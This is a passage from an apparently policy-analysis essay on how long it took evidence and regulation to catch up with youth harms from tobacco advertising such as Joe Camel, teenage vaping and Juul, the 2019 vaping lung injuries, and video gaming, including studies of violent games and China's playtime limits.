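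This is stronger evidence of cause than any comparison of heavy and light viewers, but it concerns television as a whole, and Thomas could not separate the effect of advertisements from that of hosts who chain-smoked on air. The study also assumes that people still lived in the city where they grew up, and relatives answered for about 30 percent of the men. Researchers could have attempted the comparison in the 1970s, because the survey data it uses date from 1965 to 1970.

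### Joe Camel

In 1988 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds (RJR) began advertising Camel cigarettes with Old Joe, or Joe Camel, a cartoon camel modelled on James Bond and a character from the television series *Miami Vice*, though Pierce dates the launch to 1987. In December 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published three studies on advertising and young people in one issue.

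Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues (1991), in *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, tested 229 children at ten preschools in Georgia. Each child matched 22 logos to pictures of 12 products, so a guess had a one in twelve chance of being right. About 30 percent of the 3-year-olds matched Old Joe, the Camel mascot, to a cigarette, as did 91.3 percent of the 6-year-olds (21 of 23). The 6-year-olds recognized him as well as they recognized the Disney Channel's Mickey Mouse. Children from homes with smokers did no better than the rest. The result for 6-year-olds became famous despite the small sample.

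Tobacco advertising reached small children, though they may not have liked what it sold. *The relationship between cartoon trade character recognition and attitude toward product category* (1995), a *Journal of Marketing* study of 3- to 6-year-olds, found that the children recognised Joe Camel. Older children liked most of the products in the study more than younger ones did, but not cigarettes. Pierce adds that knowing an advertisement does not by itself seem to predict later smoking.

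*RJR Nabisco's Cartoon Camel Promotes Camel Cigarettes to Children*, by DiFranza, Richards and colleagues, compared 1,055 high school students in five states with 345 adults renewing driving licences in Massachusetts. When shown an Old Joe advertisement with the product and brand hidden, 93.6 percent of the students named Camel, against 57.7 percent of the adults. More students than adults thought the advertisements looked cool (58 percent against 40 percent).

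In seven surveys of teenage smokers between 1976 and 1988, fewer than 0.5 percent preferred Camel. In the new study by DiFranza and colleagues, 32.8 percent of smokers under 18 did, compared with 8.7 percent of smokers aged 21 and over. The researchers estimated that illegal sales of Camels to children had risen from $6 million to $476 million a year.

The size of that jump is uncertain. The earlier surveys came from Georgia, Louisiana and Minnesota, and only Georgia was also in the new study. Each state contributed one school that had agreed to take part, and Camel's share among student smokers ranged from 22 percent in Massachusetts to 53 percent in New Mexico. But sampling error can hardly explain a rise from almost nothing to a third. In Georgia, the one state covered by both the earlier surveys and the new study, the share was 38 percent in the new study.

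The third study, by Pierce and colleagues, used evidence from California to ask whether advertising targets young people to start smoking.

### Choosing a brand or starting to smoke

Tobacco companies had long argued that advertising only moves existing adult smokers from one brand to another. "We don't want kids for customers," a spokesman for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, told Education Week (1992). These findings did not show that advertising made teenagers start smoking, since a third of teenage smokers could have switched to Camel from other brands. A 1996 study found teenagers three times as responsive to cigarette advertising as adults, but its lead author, Richard Pollay, said in the newspaper article *Teens More Apt Than Adults to Heed Cigarette Ads, Study Finds* that it had not addressed whether advertising made them start.

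Critics first replied with economic arguments. Fischer and colleagues note that only about 10 percent of smokers changed brands in a year, too few to justify the $3.27 billion that companies spent on marketing in 1988. A few companies also owned most of the brands, so much of the switching would have been between brands of the same company and earned it nothing. The Institute of Medicine calculated that the industry needed about 5,000 new smokers a day to replace those who quit or died.

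The companies' own documents were more damaging. DiFranza and colleagues had access to documents from litigation over Canada's advertising ban, including market research on how 11- and 12-year-olds taunt each other into smoking. They also quote an advertising consultant whose firm had been "trying very hard to influence kids who were 14 to start to smoke". RJR staff wrote in a confidential 1983 report that "younger adults are the only source of replacement smokers", and that fewer than a third of smokers started after 18. In 1993 the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, which had licensed its name for a cigarette, paid for research on the planned campaign. The researchers concluded it would appeal to children too young to buy cigarettes, and the campaign did not go ahead.

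Some of these documents prove less than critics believed. RJR's planners also wrote that smokers stay loyal to their first brand for years, and a company that believed this would compete for beginners even if its advertising persuaded nobody to start smoking. The documents are strong evidence of what companies wanted, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies knew their marketing recruited young smokers. Studies of young people are needed to show whether the marketing succeeded.

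To test whether marketing leads teenagers to smoke, Pierce and colleagues (1998) followed California teenagers who, in 1993, had never smoked and showed no inclination to. This excluded teenagers who might have liked the advertisements because they were already drawn to cigarettes. Three years later, those who had had a favourite cigarette advertisement, or who had owned or been willing to use a promotional item such as a branded T-shirt, were more likely to have moved towards smoking. After allowing for parents and friends who smoked, the researchers attributed 34 percent of experimentation with cigarettes to marketing, a figure that assumes the link is causal.

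Studies elsewhere found similar results. In Massachusetts, teenagers with both a favourite cigarette advertisement and a promotional item had more than twice the odds of becoming established smokers. In rural Vermont, young people interested in promotional items had nearly twice the odds of starting to smoke. A later national study came close to a natural experiment, because researchers were already interviewing the same boys and girls regularly when RJR launched Camel No. 9, a brand aimed at women, in 2007. The share of girls with a favourite cigarette advertisement rose by 10 percentage points to 44 percent, almost entirely because of Camel, while the boys' share did not change.

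Some economists disputed that advertising increases smoking. Nelson argued in 2003 that it might reduce smoking, because its cost raises prices and the advertisements carry health warnings. Studies of total advertising spending and total cigarette sales give mixed results, but they are poorly suited to detecting an effect on teenagers, because teenagers smoke less than 5 percent of American cigarettes and because a small change in advertising may have no measurable effect when companies already spend billions. The tobacco industry also paid for some of the sceptical research. The cohort studies are better evidence, although teenagers who want a Camel T-shirt may differ from others in ways that questionnaires miss.

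### The official conclusion

In 1992 economists at the British health department reviewed 19 statistical studies covering smokers of all ages and concluded that, on balance, advertising increases tobacco consumption. A 2003 Cochrane review of nine studies that followed adolescents over time concluded that marketing makes them more likely to start smoking. In August 2008 the US National Cancer Institute concluded in *Overview and Conclusions*, the opening chapter of a longer report, that marketing causes increased tobacco use. One of the report's editors called the evidence on young people "incontrovertible" (Medical Xpress, 2008). The surgeon general reached the same conclusion as the institute in 2012.

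According to the National Cancer Institute, it was hard to establish that advertising leads young people to smoke because researchers can rarely keep a comparison group away from advertisements, just as lead researchers could not find children without lead in their blood. In one American survey, 95 percent of students in grades 6 to 12 had seen an advertisement with Joe Camel or the Marlboro Man. Advertising may also act slowly, or influence young people through friends who saw it. In experiments, teenagers randomly assigned to see cigarette advertisements thought better of smokers, but nobody could ethically continue such an experiment until the participants took up smoking. The institute therefore relied on agreement between many kinds of study, none of which was enough alone.

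### Three rules

The broadcast ban ended anti-smoking messages as well as advertisements. Broadcasters had aired these messages since July 1967 to balance the commercials, under the Fairness Doctrine. By 1970 the messages had a market value of $75 million, about a third of the commercials' value. In the survey that Lewit and colleagues analysed, 14.6 percent of teenagers interviewed before the messages began smoked, compared with 12.4 percent of those interviewed afterwards. They calculated that the ban would be as effective as the messages it displaced. In a 1979 article now hosted online by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Gideon Doron argued that the ban had served the industry's interests.

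Philip Morris spent $1.25 million on the final day of cigarette commercials, according to Reason's *Cowboys, Camels, and Kids*. Inflation-adjusted marketing budgets then fell by nearly a quarter but had recovered by 1975, as companies moved the money to other kinds of promotion. The share of 12- to 18-year-olds who smoked regularly was 15.2 percent in 1970 and 15.6 percent in 1974. Pierce dates the decline in smoking initiation to 1973. Among high school seniors, daily smoking fell from 29 percent in 1977 to 20 percent in 1981. The seniors of 1981 were about eight when the commercials stopped, so a delayed effect is plausible, but it is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the 1970s.

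The decline in daily smoking among seniors slowed after 1981, and their rate was still 17.2 percent in 1992. Pierce blames the Joe Camel campaign for ending a 12-year fall in the number of teenagers who started smoking. But the decline in daily smoking had slowed seven years before the campaign, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

In November 1998, 46 states and the major cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement. It prohibited cartoons, billboards, branded merchandise and advertising aimed at young people, and funded anti-smoking campaigns. Youth smoking then began a long decline, though *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* notes that other tobacco policies took effect in the same period. Price may have mattered more than the advertising limits. One analysis found that the settlement's price increases cut cigarette consumption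 per person by 8.3 percent, while extra marketing added back 2.7 to 4.7 percent. Teenagers are especially sensitive to price. Lewit and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent price rise cuts the share of teenagers who smoke by about 12 percent. The companies understood this too. Their marketing spending rose by 243 percent after inflation between 1996 and 2003, and most of the money went on discounts.

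The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a tobacco marketing rule in 1996, but the Supreme Court held that the agency had no authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority in the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, and in March 2010 the FDA reissued the rule, which prohibits branded merchandise and brand sponsorship of sports and concerts. Cigarette smoking among teenagers had already been falling for about a decade, so it is difficult to say how much the Act contributed to the decline, and e-cigarettes soon made its effect harder to judge.

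Of the three measures, the settlement is the most likely to have cut youth smoking, but it combined limits on marketing with higher prices and public campaigns. The limits alone may have done little, because companies usually respond to partial bans by moving their spending elsewhere. A study of 22 wealthy countries estimated that complete bans on tobacco marketing would have cut consumption by 7.4 percent. All three American measures were partial, and the Supreme Court's broad protection of commercial speech under the First Amendment makes a complete ban unlikely.

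### The six dates and two lags

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | About 1940 | Cigarettes have become the main form of tobacco in the United States. This stands in for the share of children exposed to marketing, which nobody measured. |
| Warning | 1964 at the latest | The industry adopts an advertising code. DiFranza and colleagues cite it among the industry's assurances that it does not advertise to under-21s, so the concern was already public. |
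| Rule | 1971 | The broadcast ban takes effect. |
| Effect | 1973 | Fewer adolescents begin to start smoking each year, though the cause is uncertain and the decline later stalls. |
| Evidence | 1981 | Lewit and colleagues link television viewing to teenage smoking. Thomas publishes a design that can show cause in 2019. |
| Acceptance | 2008 | The National Cancer Institute concludes that marketing causes increased tobacco use. |

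*Early life exposure to cigarette smoking and adult and old-age male mortality* dates the dominance of cigarettes to the end of the 1930s, which is the adoption date used here. The evidence lag is then about 40 years, and the response lag is minus 10 years. Counting from Duke's campaigns in the late nineteenth century would make the evidence lag about 90 years.

For Joe Camel alone, the delay was about three years, from the launch in 1988 to the studies of December 1991. Those studies found that 98 percent of the students surveyed had seen him, but they measured only recognition, appeal and brand choice. Adjusted evidence that marketing led teenagers towards smoking came from the California cohort in 1998, ten years after the launch. The settlement that banned cartoons followed the same year, so the response lag is seven years if counted from the 1991 studies and zero if counted from the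 cohort study.

The three-year result was possible because seven earlier surveys had recorded which brands teenagers smoked, and Camel's share was so close to zero that any success would stand out. The campaign also had a single, recognisable character, which researchers could show to children in quick recognition tests borrowed from market research. Medical groups already opposed to tobacco were ready to pay for the work, which sped it up but also gave the industry grounds to question it. Most importantly, smoking's dangers were already settled, so a change in which cigarettes teenagers bought was enough to raise the alarm, and researchers did not have to wait for anyone to fall ill.

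## E-cigarettes: a rise in teenage use that surveys caught quickly

Researchers were already asking students about vaping every year when a new kind of e-cigarette spread through American high schools in 2017 and 2018. An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. E-cigarettes reached the American market in 2007, and by 2011 researchers had their first national estimate of teenage use, which was that 1.5 percent of high school students had vaped in the previous month. Researchers who studied lead and early cigarette advertising had no such baseline.

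### How the surveys work

The National Youth Tobacco Survey, which the CDC and the FDA ran together for years, covers grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. It began in 1999 and has been annual since 2011, when it first asked about e-cigarettes. Organisers randomly select counties, then schools within them, then whole classes. *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Gentzke and colleagues, 2019) reports that 19,018 students took part during a lesson in 2019. Fieldwork that year ended on 24 May, and the full results came out on 6 December.

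Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey of all kinds of drug use, has questioned 12th-graders, who are mostly 17 or 18, every year since 1975, and 8th- and 10th-graders since 1991. The team surveys schools in spring and publishes the results in December. The survey added questions about e-cigarettes in 2014 and began to measure nicotine vaping separately in 2017.

A third survey, the CDC's Youth Risk Behavior Survey, has asked high school students about vaping every two years since 2015. All three surveys include some 18-year-olds.

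### Juul and the jump of 2018

Juul went on sale in June 2015. It looked like a USB stick, came in sweet flavours and contained nicotine salts, which let people inhale more nicotine with less discomfort. Annual sales rose from 2.2 million units in 2016 to 16.2 million in 2017, according to *Tobacco Product Use Among High School Students* (Creamer, Everett Jones et al., 2020). By December 2018 Juul accounted for about three quarters of US spending on e-cigarettes. Sales figures do not include buyers' ages, so it took the school surveys of spring 2018 to show how many teenagers were vaping.

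| Vaped in the past 30 days | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| National Youth Tobacco Survey, grades 9–12 | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| Monitoring the Future, grade 12 (nicotine) | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Monitoring the Future, grade 10 (nicotine) | 8.2% | 16.1% |
| Monitoring the Future, grade 8 (nicotine) | 3.5% | 6.1% |

The first row comes from Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues (2018), in *Notes from the Field*, and the others from Miech, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *Adolescent Vaping and Nicotine Use in 2017–2018*. The two separate teams found nearly the same rise. According to the University of Michigan's *National Adolescent Drug Trends in 2018* (2018), the rise among 12th-graders was the largest of more than a thousand year-to-year changes in past-month drug use that the Michigan team had reported since 1975, and twice the previous record.

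Officials reacted within the year. In September 2018 the FDA sent more than 1,300 warning letters and fines to shops that had sold e-cigarettes to minors. On 18 December, the day after the Michigan results came out, the surgeon general issued an advisory that called youth vaping an epidemic.

A slower rise would have been harder to detect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change among 12th-graders ran from 6.5 to 13.4 percentage points, so a true rise of 2 points would have been indistinguishable from chance. Less frequent surveys would also have delayed detection. In the survey run every two years, past-month vaping was 24.1 percent in 2015, 13.2 percent in 2017 and 32.7 percent in 2019. Anyone relying on that survey alone would have thought vaping was declining until Creamer and colleagues published the 2019 figure in August 2020.

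The survey questions also lagged behind the market. Juul had been the best-selling American e-cigarette since December 2017, but the 2018 National Youth Tobacco Survey named only eight other brands as examples. Some students who "juuled" may not have thought of themselves as e-cigarette users. (Surveys of AI use face the same problem, and AI brands change even faster.) The 2019 questionnaire named Juul, showed pictures of the products and moved from paper to tablets. That year, 27.5 percent of high school students reported current e-cigarette use, but Wang and colleagues did not test the change from 2018 for statistical significance, because some of the increase could have come from the new format.

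### Signs of dependence, and the wait for disease

The surveys also showed heavier use. Among high school students who vaped, the share doing so on at least 20 of the past 30 days rose from 20.0 percent in 2017 to 27.7 percent in 2018. In 2019, a quarter of students who used any tobacco product reported cravings in the past month, and 13.7 percent wanted to use one within half an hour of waking. These are symptoms of dependence, though a school questionnaire is not enough to diagnose it.

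The share of users who vape daily is easy to misread because it rises when casual users quit. *Electronic Vapor Product Use Among High School Students* (Oliver, Everett Jones and colleagues) reports that daily vaping fell from 7.2 percent of all high school students in 2019 to 5.0 percent in 2021, while past-month vaping fell faster, from 32.7 to 18.0 percent. Daily vapers therefore rose from 22 to 28 percent of past-month users, even though there were fewer of them.

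Any long-term disease from vaping would take much longer to detect. Someone who took up Juul at 15 in 2018 is only 23 now, and the cancers and chronic lung disease that cigarettes cause usually appear decades after people start. The aerosol can contain heavy metals and ultrafine particles, which worries doctors, but they can't work out a rate of illness from that. In January 2018 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found moderate evidence that vaping makes adolescents cough and wheeze more, but no evidence either way on whether it causes chronic lung disease. Many vapers have also smoked, so future studies will have trouble separating the effects of the two.

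### Does vaping lead to smoking?

Researchers could study one possible harm sooner, which was that vaping might lead teenagers to smoke cigarettes. Leventhal and colleagues (2015) followed about 2,500 students in Los Angeles, aged 14 on average, who had never smoked. Six months later, 31 percent of those who had tried e-cigarettes at the start had smoked cigarettes, cigars or a hookah, compared with 8 percent of the others. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for family, friends and personality. Soneji and colleagues (2017) pooled nine such studies of people aged 14 to 30. About 23 percent of those who had vaped went on to try cigarettes, compared with 7 percent of those who hadn't. After adjustment, the odds were still about three and a half times as high for those who had vaped.

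Hardly anyone disputes that teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, but researchers disagree about whether they would have smoked anyway. A 14-year-old who takes risks and has friends who smoke is more likely to try both products, and no questionnaire fully measures that disposition.

National trends fit the sceptics' view better. Between 2017 and 2019, past-month vaping among high school students more than doubled, while cigarette smoking fell from 8.8 to 6.0 percent. *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a smoking rate of 1.7 percent. If vaping were a strong cause of smoking, a rise this large should have at least slowed the decline. Perhaps it did for a while, since the Michigan team found no significant fall in smoking among 8th- and 10th-graders in 2018. But a large lasting effect is hard to reconcile with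 smoking rates this low.

American states banned e-cigarette sales to minors at different times, but natural experiments based on those bans have not settled whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke or replaces smoking. Friedman (2015) found that the bans increased smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds by 0.9 percentage points, which suggests that some teenagers had been vaping instead of smoking. Abouk and Adams (2017) found that smoking among 12th-graders fell after such bans. The National Academies concluded in 2018 that there was "substantial evidence" that vaping raises young people's risk of trying cigarettes. In a 2025 review, Begh and colleagues confirmed that young people who vape are more likely to smoke later, but judged it unclear whether one causes the other.

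### The lung injuries of 2019

In July 2019 doctors at a children's hospital in Wisconsin reported a cluster of previously healthy teenagers with severely damaged lungs, all of whom had vaped. The CDC and state health departments began looking for similar patients, and by mid-August they had found 94 possible cases in 14 states. On 6 September the CDC advised people to consider avoiding e-cigarettes while it investigated.

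That same day, investigators in Wisconsin and Illinois published details of the first 53 patients. Of these, 84 percent had vaped THC, the main intoxicating chemical in cannabis, often from cartridges bought informally. On 8 November the CDC announced that it had found vitamin E acetate, an oil that sellers used to dilute THC liquid, in lung fluid from all 29 patients tested. In December a larger comparison found it in 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 healthy people.

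Investigators identified the likely cause about four months after the first cluster of cases. By 18 February 2020 the CDC had counted 2,807 cases that led to hospitalisation or death, including 68 deaths. New cases had peaked in September 2019. About 15 percent of the hospitalised patients were under 18. About 14 percent said they had vaped only nicotine, though patients may hide cannabis use. The CDC never ruled out a role for other chemicals.

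The early advice warned people against the wrong product, nicotine e-cigarettes. Massachusetts stopped the sale of all vaping products, including nicotine ones, in September 2019, and the CDC withdrew its general advice against nicotine e-cigarettes only in January 2020. The official name for the illness still refers to e-cigarettes. Blaming them could have led adults who had switched from smoking to go back to it, and people who vaped THC to assume that their own cartridges were safe. The CDC had reason to give broad advice at first, because people were dying and it did not yet know the cause. But nicotine e-cigarettes had been on sale for 12 years without such an outbreak, which suggested that something newer was responsible. The Michigan survey had also shown that past-month cannabis vaping among 12th-graders rose from 4.9 percent in 2017 to 7.5 percent in 2018.

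School surveys were too small to detect the illness itself. Roughly 400 of the hospitalised patients were under 18, and about 5.4 million students vaped in 2019, or about 75 cases per million student vapers. At that rate, the roughly 3,800 student vapers in the 2019 survey would have included about 0.3 cases on average. Doctors noticed the illness because the patients were young, gravely ill and arrived close together.

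### The rules and what followed

A federal rule had barred sales to under-18s since August 2016, so an age limit was in force throughout the Juul surge. The 2019 figures from Creamer and colleagues help to explain how under-18s still got e-cigarettes. Only 8.1 percent of users aged 17 or under usually bought them in a shop, while 42.8 percent borrowed them and 21.3 percent gave someone else money to buy them. Among users aged 18 and over, 56.4 percent bought them in a shop. Many high schools therefore had students who could legally buy e-cigarettes and pass them on to younger students. Congress raised the minimum age for all tobacco products to 21 on 20 December 2019.

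In January 2020 the FDA announced that it would act against cartridges like Juul's in any flavour except tobacco and menthol. The policy did not cover disposable e-cigarettes, and teenagers switched to them. By 2025 two thirds of student vapers mostly used disposables and 89.4 percent used flavours, according to *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026).

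Teenage vaping fell steeply in 2020. Gentzke, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, found that 19.6 percent of high school students had vaped in the past month, down from 27.5 percent the year before. The survey stopped in mid-March 2020 as schools closed, so the pandemic cannot explain the drop. The higher minimum age and the flavour policy probably account for only part of it, because they were only weeks old by then, the lung injuries had been in the news for months, and Juul had already withdrawn its sweet flavours. The share of high school students who vaped was 7.8 percent in 2024 and 7.1 percent in 2025.

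Federal policy has since loosened. In May 2026 the FDA authorised four products made by Glas, including the first fruit flavours, mango and blueberry. The devices have age locks. An agency memo found no significant difference between these flavours and tobacco flavour in helping smokers switch (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). In August an appeals court overturned FDA refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The same month the FDA cleared a new Juul device with age verification (CBS News, 2026, *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*).

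The monitoring has weakened as well. The National Youth Tobacco Survey's overall response rate fell from 66.3 percent in 2019 to 33.4 percent in 2024, and the school and student rates for 2025 imply about 30 percent. Fieldwork for the 2025 survey ended on 4 April 2025, but the results appeared more than 14 months later, on 23 June 2026 (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026). With that delay, a jump like the one in 2018 would have an extra school year to spread before anyone published it. Glantz (2026), in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA's permissive policy*, notes that the government has eliminated the CDC's smoking office. The FDA is running the 2026 survey.

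Glantz, a critic of the FDA's policy, reports that 35.4 percent of student vapers used e-cigarettes daily in 2025, while Seaman Jones and colleagues report 27.5 percent from the same survey. Both figures are far above the 9.4 percent that Glantz reports for 2014.

### The six dates and two lags

The table tracks nicotine addiction and later smoking, the harms that officials were trying to prevent.

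| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2009 | The FDA publicises health experts' concern that e-cigarettes could increase nicotine addiction and tobacco use among young people. |
| Evidence | 2015 | Leventhal and colleagues link vaping to later smoking. Studies of state sales bans, which could show cause, begin the same year and disagree. |
| Rule | 2016 | A federal ban on sales to under-18s takes effect. |
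| Acceptance | 2016 | The surgeon general concludes that nicotine can cause addiction in adolescents who vape. The National Academies accept a raised risk of smoking in 2018, which remains disputed. |
| Adoption | 2019 | 50.1 percent of high school students have tried vaping. |
| Effect | 2020 | Past-month vaping among high school students falls by more than a quarter. |

The evidence lag is minus 4 years and the response lag is 1 year. The adoption date is debatable, because 44.9 percent of high school students had already tried vaping in 2015. Counting from that year would make the evidence lag zero. Past-month use did not reach half in any of the surveys. There is still no evidence date for chronic disease, 19 years after e-cigarettes reached the American market.

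## Online gaming: rules that came before firm evidence

Politicians began restricting video games for children's sake before researchers had agreed that games did any harm, and researchers still disagree. The oldest worry is that violent games make young people aggressive. Several Asian governments have been more concerned about compulsive play, which means playing so much that the rest of life suffers. More recently, American families and state governments have sued over adults who use games to contact and abuse children. Each worry calls for a different kind of evidence and has its own dates. (Loot boxes raise a separate worry about gambling.)

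### Violent games

US senators held hearings on video game violence in December 1993 and March 1994, after complaints about the new games Mortal Kombat and Night Trap. In September 1994 the industry's trade association responded by setting up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which gives games age ratings and describes their content. The industry runs the system, so it does not count as a binding rule.

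Some American lawmakers tried to restrict sales of violent games to minors, but in 2011 the Supreme Court refused to uphold such laws. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) summarises the Court's reason as insufficient evidence that games cause harm. The government had to meet a much higher standard than the "significant risk" the D.C. Circuit had accepted as enough to restrict leaded petrol, because games count as speech under the First Amendment.

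Most of the early studies linking violent games to aggression date from the 2000s, according to *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Egami, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). In 2015 an American Psychological Association task force reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that violent games are linked to aggression but that there was too little evidence to link them to criminal violence, *Time* reported. In 2020 the association again said that the evidence did not support a causal link with violent behaviour, according to *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024).

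Much of the early research gave researchers wide freedom in how they measured aggression. More than 125 papers have used the most common laboratory test, scoring it in more than 155 different ways. Researchers who can choose a score after seeing the data are more likely to find a link by chance. Many surveys also asked teenagers to rate both their own aggression and the violence in their games, so teenagers who exaggerated both could create an apparent link.

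Przybylski and Weinstein tried to remove both problems. They fixed their hypothesis and analysis in a plan that a journal reviewed before they surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds. The teenagers named up to three games they had played most in the past month and reported how long they played each. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up the games' official European ratings for violence. A parent or carer separately answered questions about each teenager's behaviour, such as whether he or she often fought with other children.

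Earlier surveys implied a correlation of about 0.21 between playing violent games and aggression, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Przybylski and Weinstein found a correlation of 0.01 after adjusting for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers considered themselves, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. They also found a correlation of 0.25 between carers' ratings of the teenagers' aggression and the teenagers' agreement that they played games a lot. They point out that they could have presented that as their main result if they had not fixed their plan in advance.

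Researchers who still see an effect object to the adjustment for aggressive temperament. If violent games make teenagers irritable, and irritable teenagers get into more fights, then comparing equally irritable teenagers would show no effect of games, because the adjustment removes the route by which games act. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) makes this objection, criticises the measures of aggression and violence, and reports that the link reappears in the same data after corrections. Miles-Novelo (2022) had reached almost identical conclusions in the dissertation *Media effects research*. But the correlation in the original data was only 0.08 before any adjustment, so the choice of adjustments cannot explain the whole gap between 0.01 and 0.21. The critics' result must depend partly on their new way of scoring the violence in each game.

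Cohort studies are better evidence on this question. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 of them, with more than 17,000 participants and average ages from 9 to 19. After all adjustments, participants whose violent play was one standard deviation above average later scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher on physical aggression. That difference would be less than a fifth of a point on the questionnaire the British carers filled in, which is scored from 5 to 15.

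Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a similar average effect of 0.059. In the studies with the best methods, it fell to 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. It was also slightly smaller in longer studies, although an effect that builds up should grow with time. The team had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to matter, but one reviewer of the paper argued for a cutoff of about 0.04 and another for about 0.2.

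The two sides therefore disagree less about the numbers than about how to interpret them. Believers in the effect argue that a small increase in aggression matters when millions of children play. A statistical comparison of the rival meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) found that they all point to an increase in aggression in most settings, almost always a small one. However, pooling cannot remove a bias that many of the original studies share.

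The dispute continued in 2026 over data on Czech adolescents. In *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026), Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data and found that adolescents who played more violent games than their peers were also more aggressive. But individuals were less aggressive when they played more violent games than usual. Teng and Bushman argue that the harm may build up before a study begins, and so appear only as a difference between people. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026), Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, who collected the data, reply that the link should then be stronger in older participants, and that neither team found this. Another possible explanation is that aggressive teenagers choose violent games.

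The effect on everyday aggression is probably tiny, if it exists at all, and there is no good evidence that games cause serious violence.

### A disputed diagnosis

Governments were worried about compulsive play a decade before it appeared in any diagnostic manual. According to *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), China began restricting consoles around 2000 and Thailand imposed a night curfew on online gaming in 2003. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, not an established diagnosis. In 2019 the World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its International Classification of Diseases. The diagnosis requires that people have lost control over their gaming, put it before other activities and carry on despite harm, normally for at least a year.

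Supporters of the diagnosis say gaming addiction is common and linked to isolation, other psychological problems and low life satisfaction. Critics reply that heavy gaming is often a way of coping with another problem, such as trouble at home or depression, which may go unaddressed if the gaming is treated as an illness. They add that reasonable analyses of the same data can find a positive link between playing time and wellbeing, a negative one or none. Egami and colleagues report that the diagnosis has stigmatised many young people for whom gaming is a normal part of life.

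Estimates of how many players have a problem depend heavily on the criteria, and critics say that questionnaires greatly exaggerate the number in real distress. Researchers also disagree on what counts as heavy play. One study used a cutoff of two hours a day, another used more than 30 hours a week, and a third proposal requires more than four hours a day on six days a week. A teenager who plays for three hours every day meets only the first of these standards. In the Japanese survey that Egami and colleagues analysed, about 31 percent of people who reported their playing time spent at least an hour a day on video games, but only 5.5 percent spent more than three. The British teenagers in the violence study averaged about two hours a day on violent games alone, so the lowest cutoff would class many ordinary teenagers as heavy players.

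Time spent gaming is also a poor guide to who needs help. In interviews that Zendle and colleagues describe, distressed players said that gaming kept them from what they wanted to do in life, while competitive players could play for long hours without distress because gaming was part of what they wanted to do.

### Curfews and daily limits

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea's "Cinderella law" barred online game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and early morning. An analysis of survey answers suggested that the law had not reduced playing time, but people are bad at estimating how long they play.

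China went much further. From November 2019, game companies had to stop under-18s from playing for more than an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut the allowance to one hour a day, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 limits with records of playing time instead of survey answers. Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, supplied about 7 billion hours of data from some 2.4 billion Chinese player profiles, covering the 11 weeks before and after the rule. The share of profiles with heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days of the week, was 0.77 percent before the rule and 0.88 percent afterwards. The researchers had decided beforehand that only a doubling or halving of the odds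 would count as meaningful, so they did not treat this rise as a real change. They found no reduction after the 2021 rule either.

The study shows that the limits did not reduce heavy gaming overall in these games, but its data did not include players' ages, so it cannot show whether the limits reduced gaming by children. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4 percent of playing time in its games in September 2020. If minors' share was similar in the Unity data, total playing time would have fallen by about 6 percent even if every child had stopped. Average time per profile rose by 7 percent over the study period, and heavy play rose at least as much in several countries without new limits, including Belgium and Sweden. Normal changes in adults' play could therefore have offset the drop in children's play, even if the limits had worked completely.

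Zendle and colleagues still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Children could borrow an adult's account, hide their location or switch to small companies that did not check ages. Unity's data come mostly from small developers, so the result may not apply to Tencent, which says it enforces the limits. Game companies have records that could settle the question but have not given independent researchers data on their underage players.

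### Consoles by lottery

The best evidence on whether ordinary gaming affects wellbeing comes from Japan, where shops ran short of Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 consoles during the pandemic and held lotteries for the right to buy one. Egami and colleagues used the lotteries as a natural experiment. They surveyed 97,602 people aged 10 to 69 in five rounds between December 2020 and March 2022, and based their main analysis on 8,192 respondents who had entered a lottery. Winners and losers were similar on nearly all of the 30 background measures the team checked.

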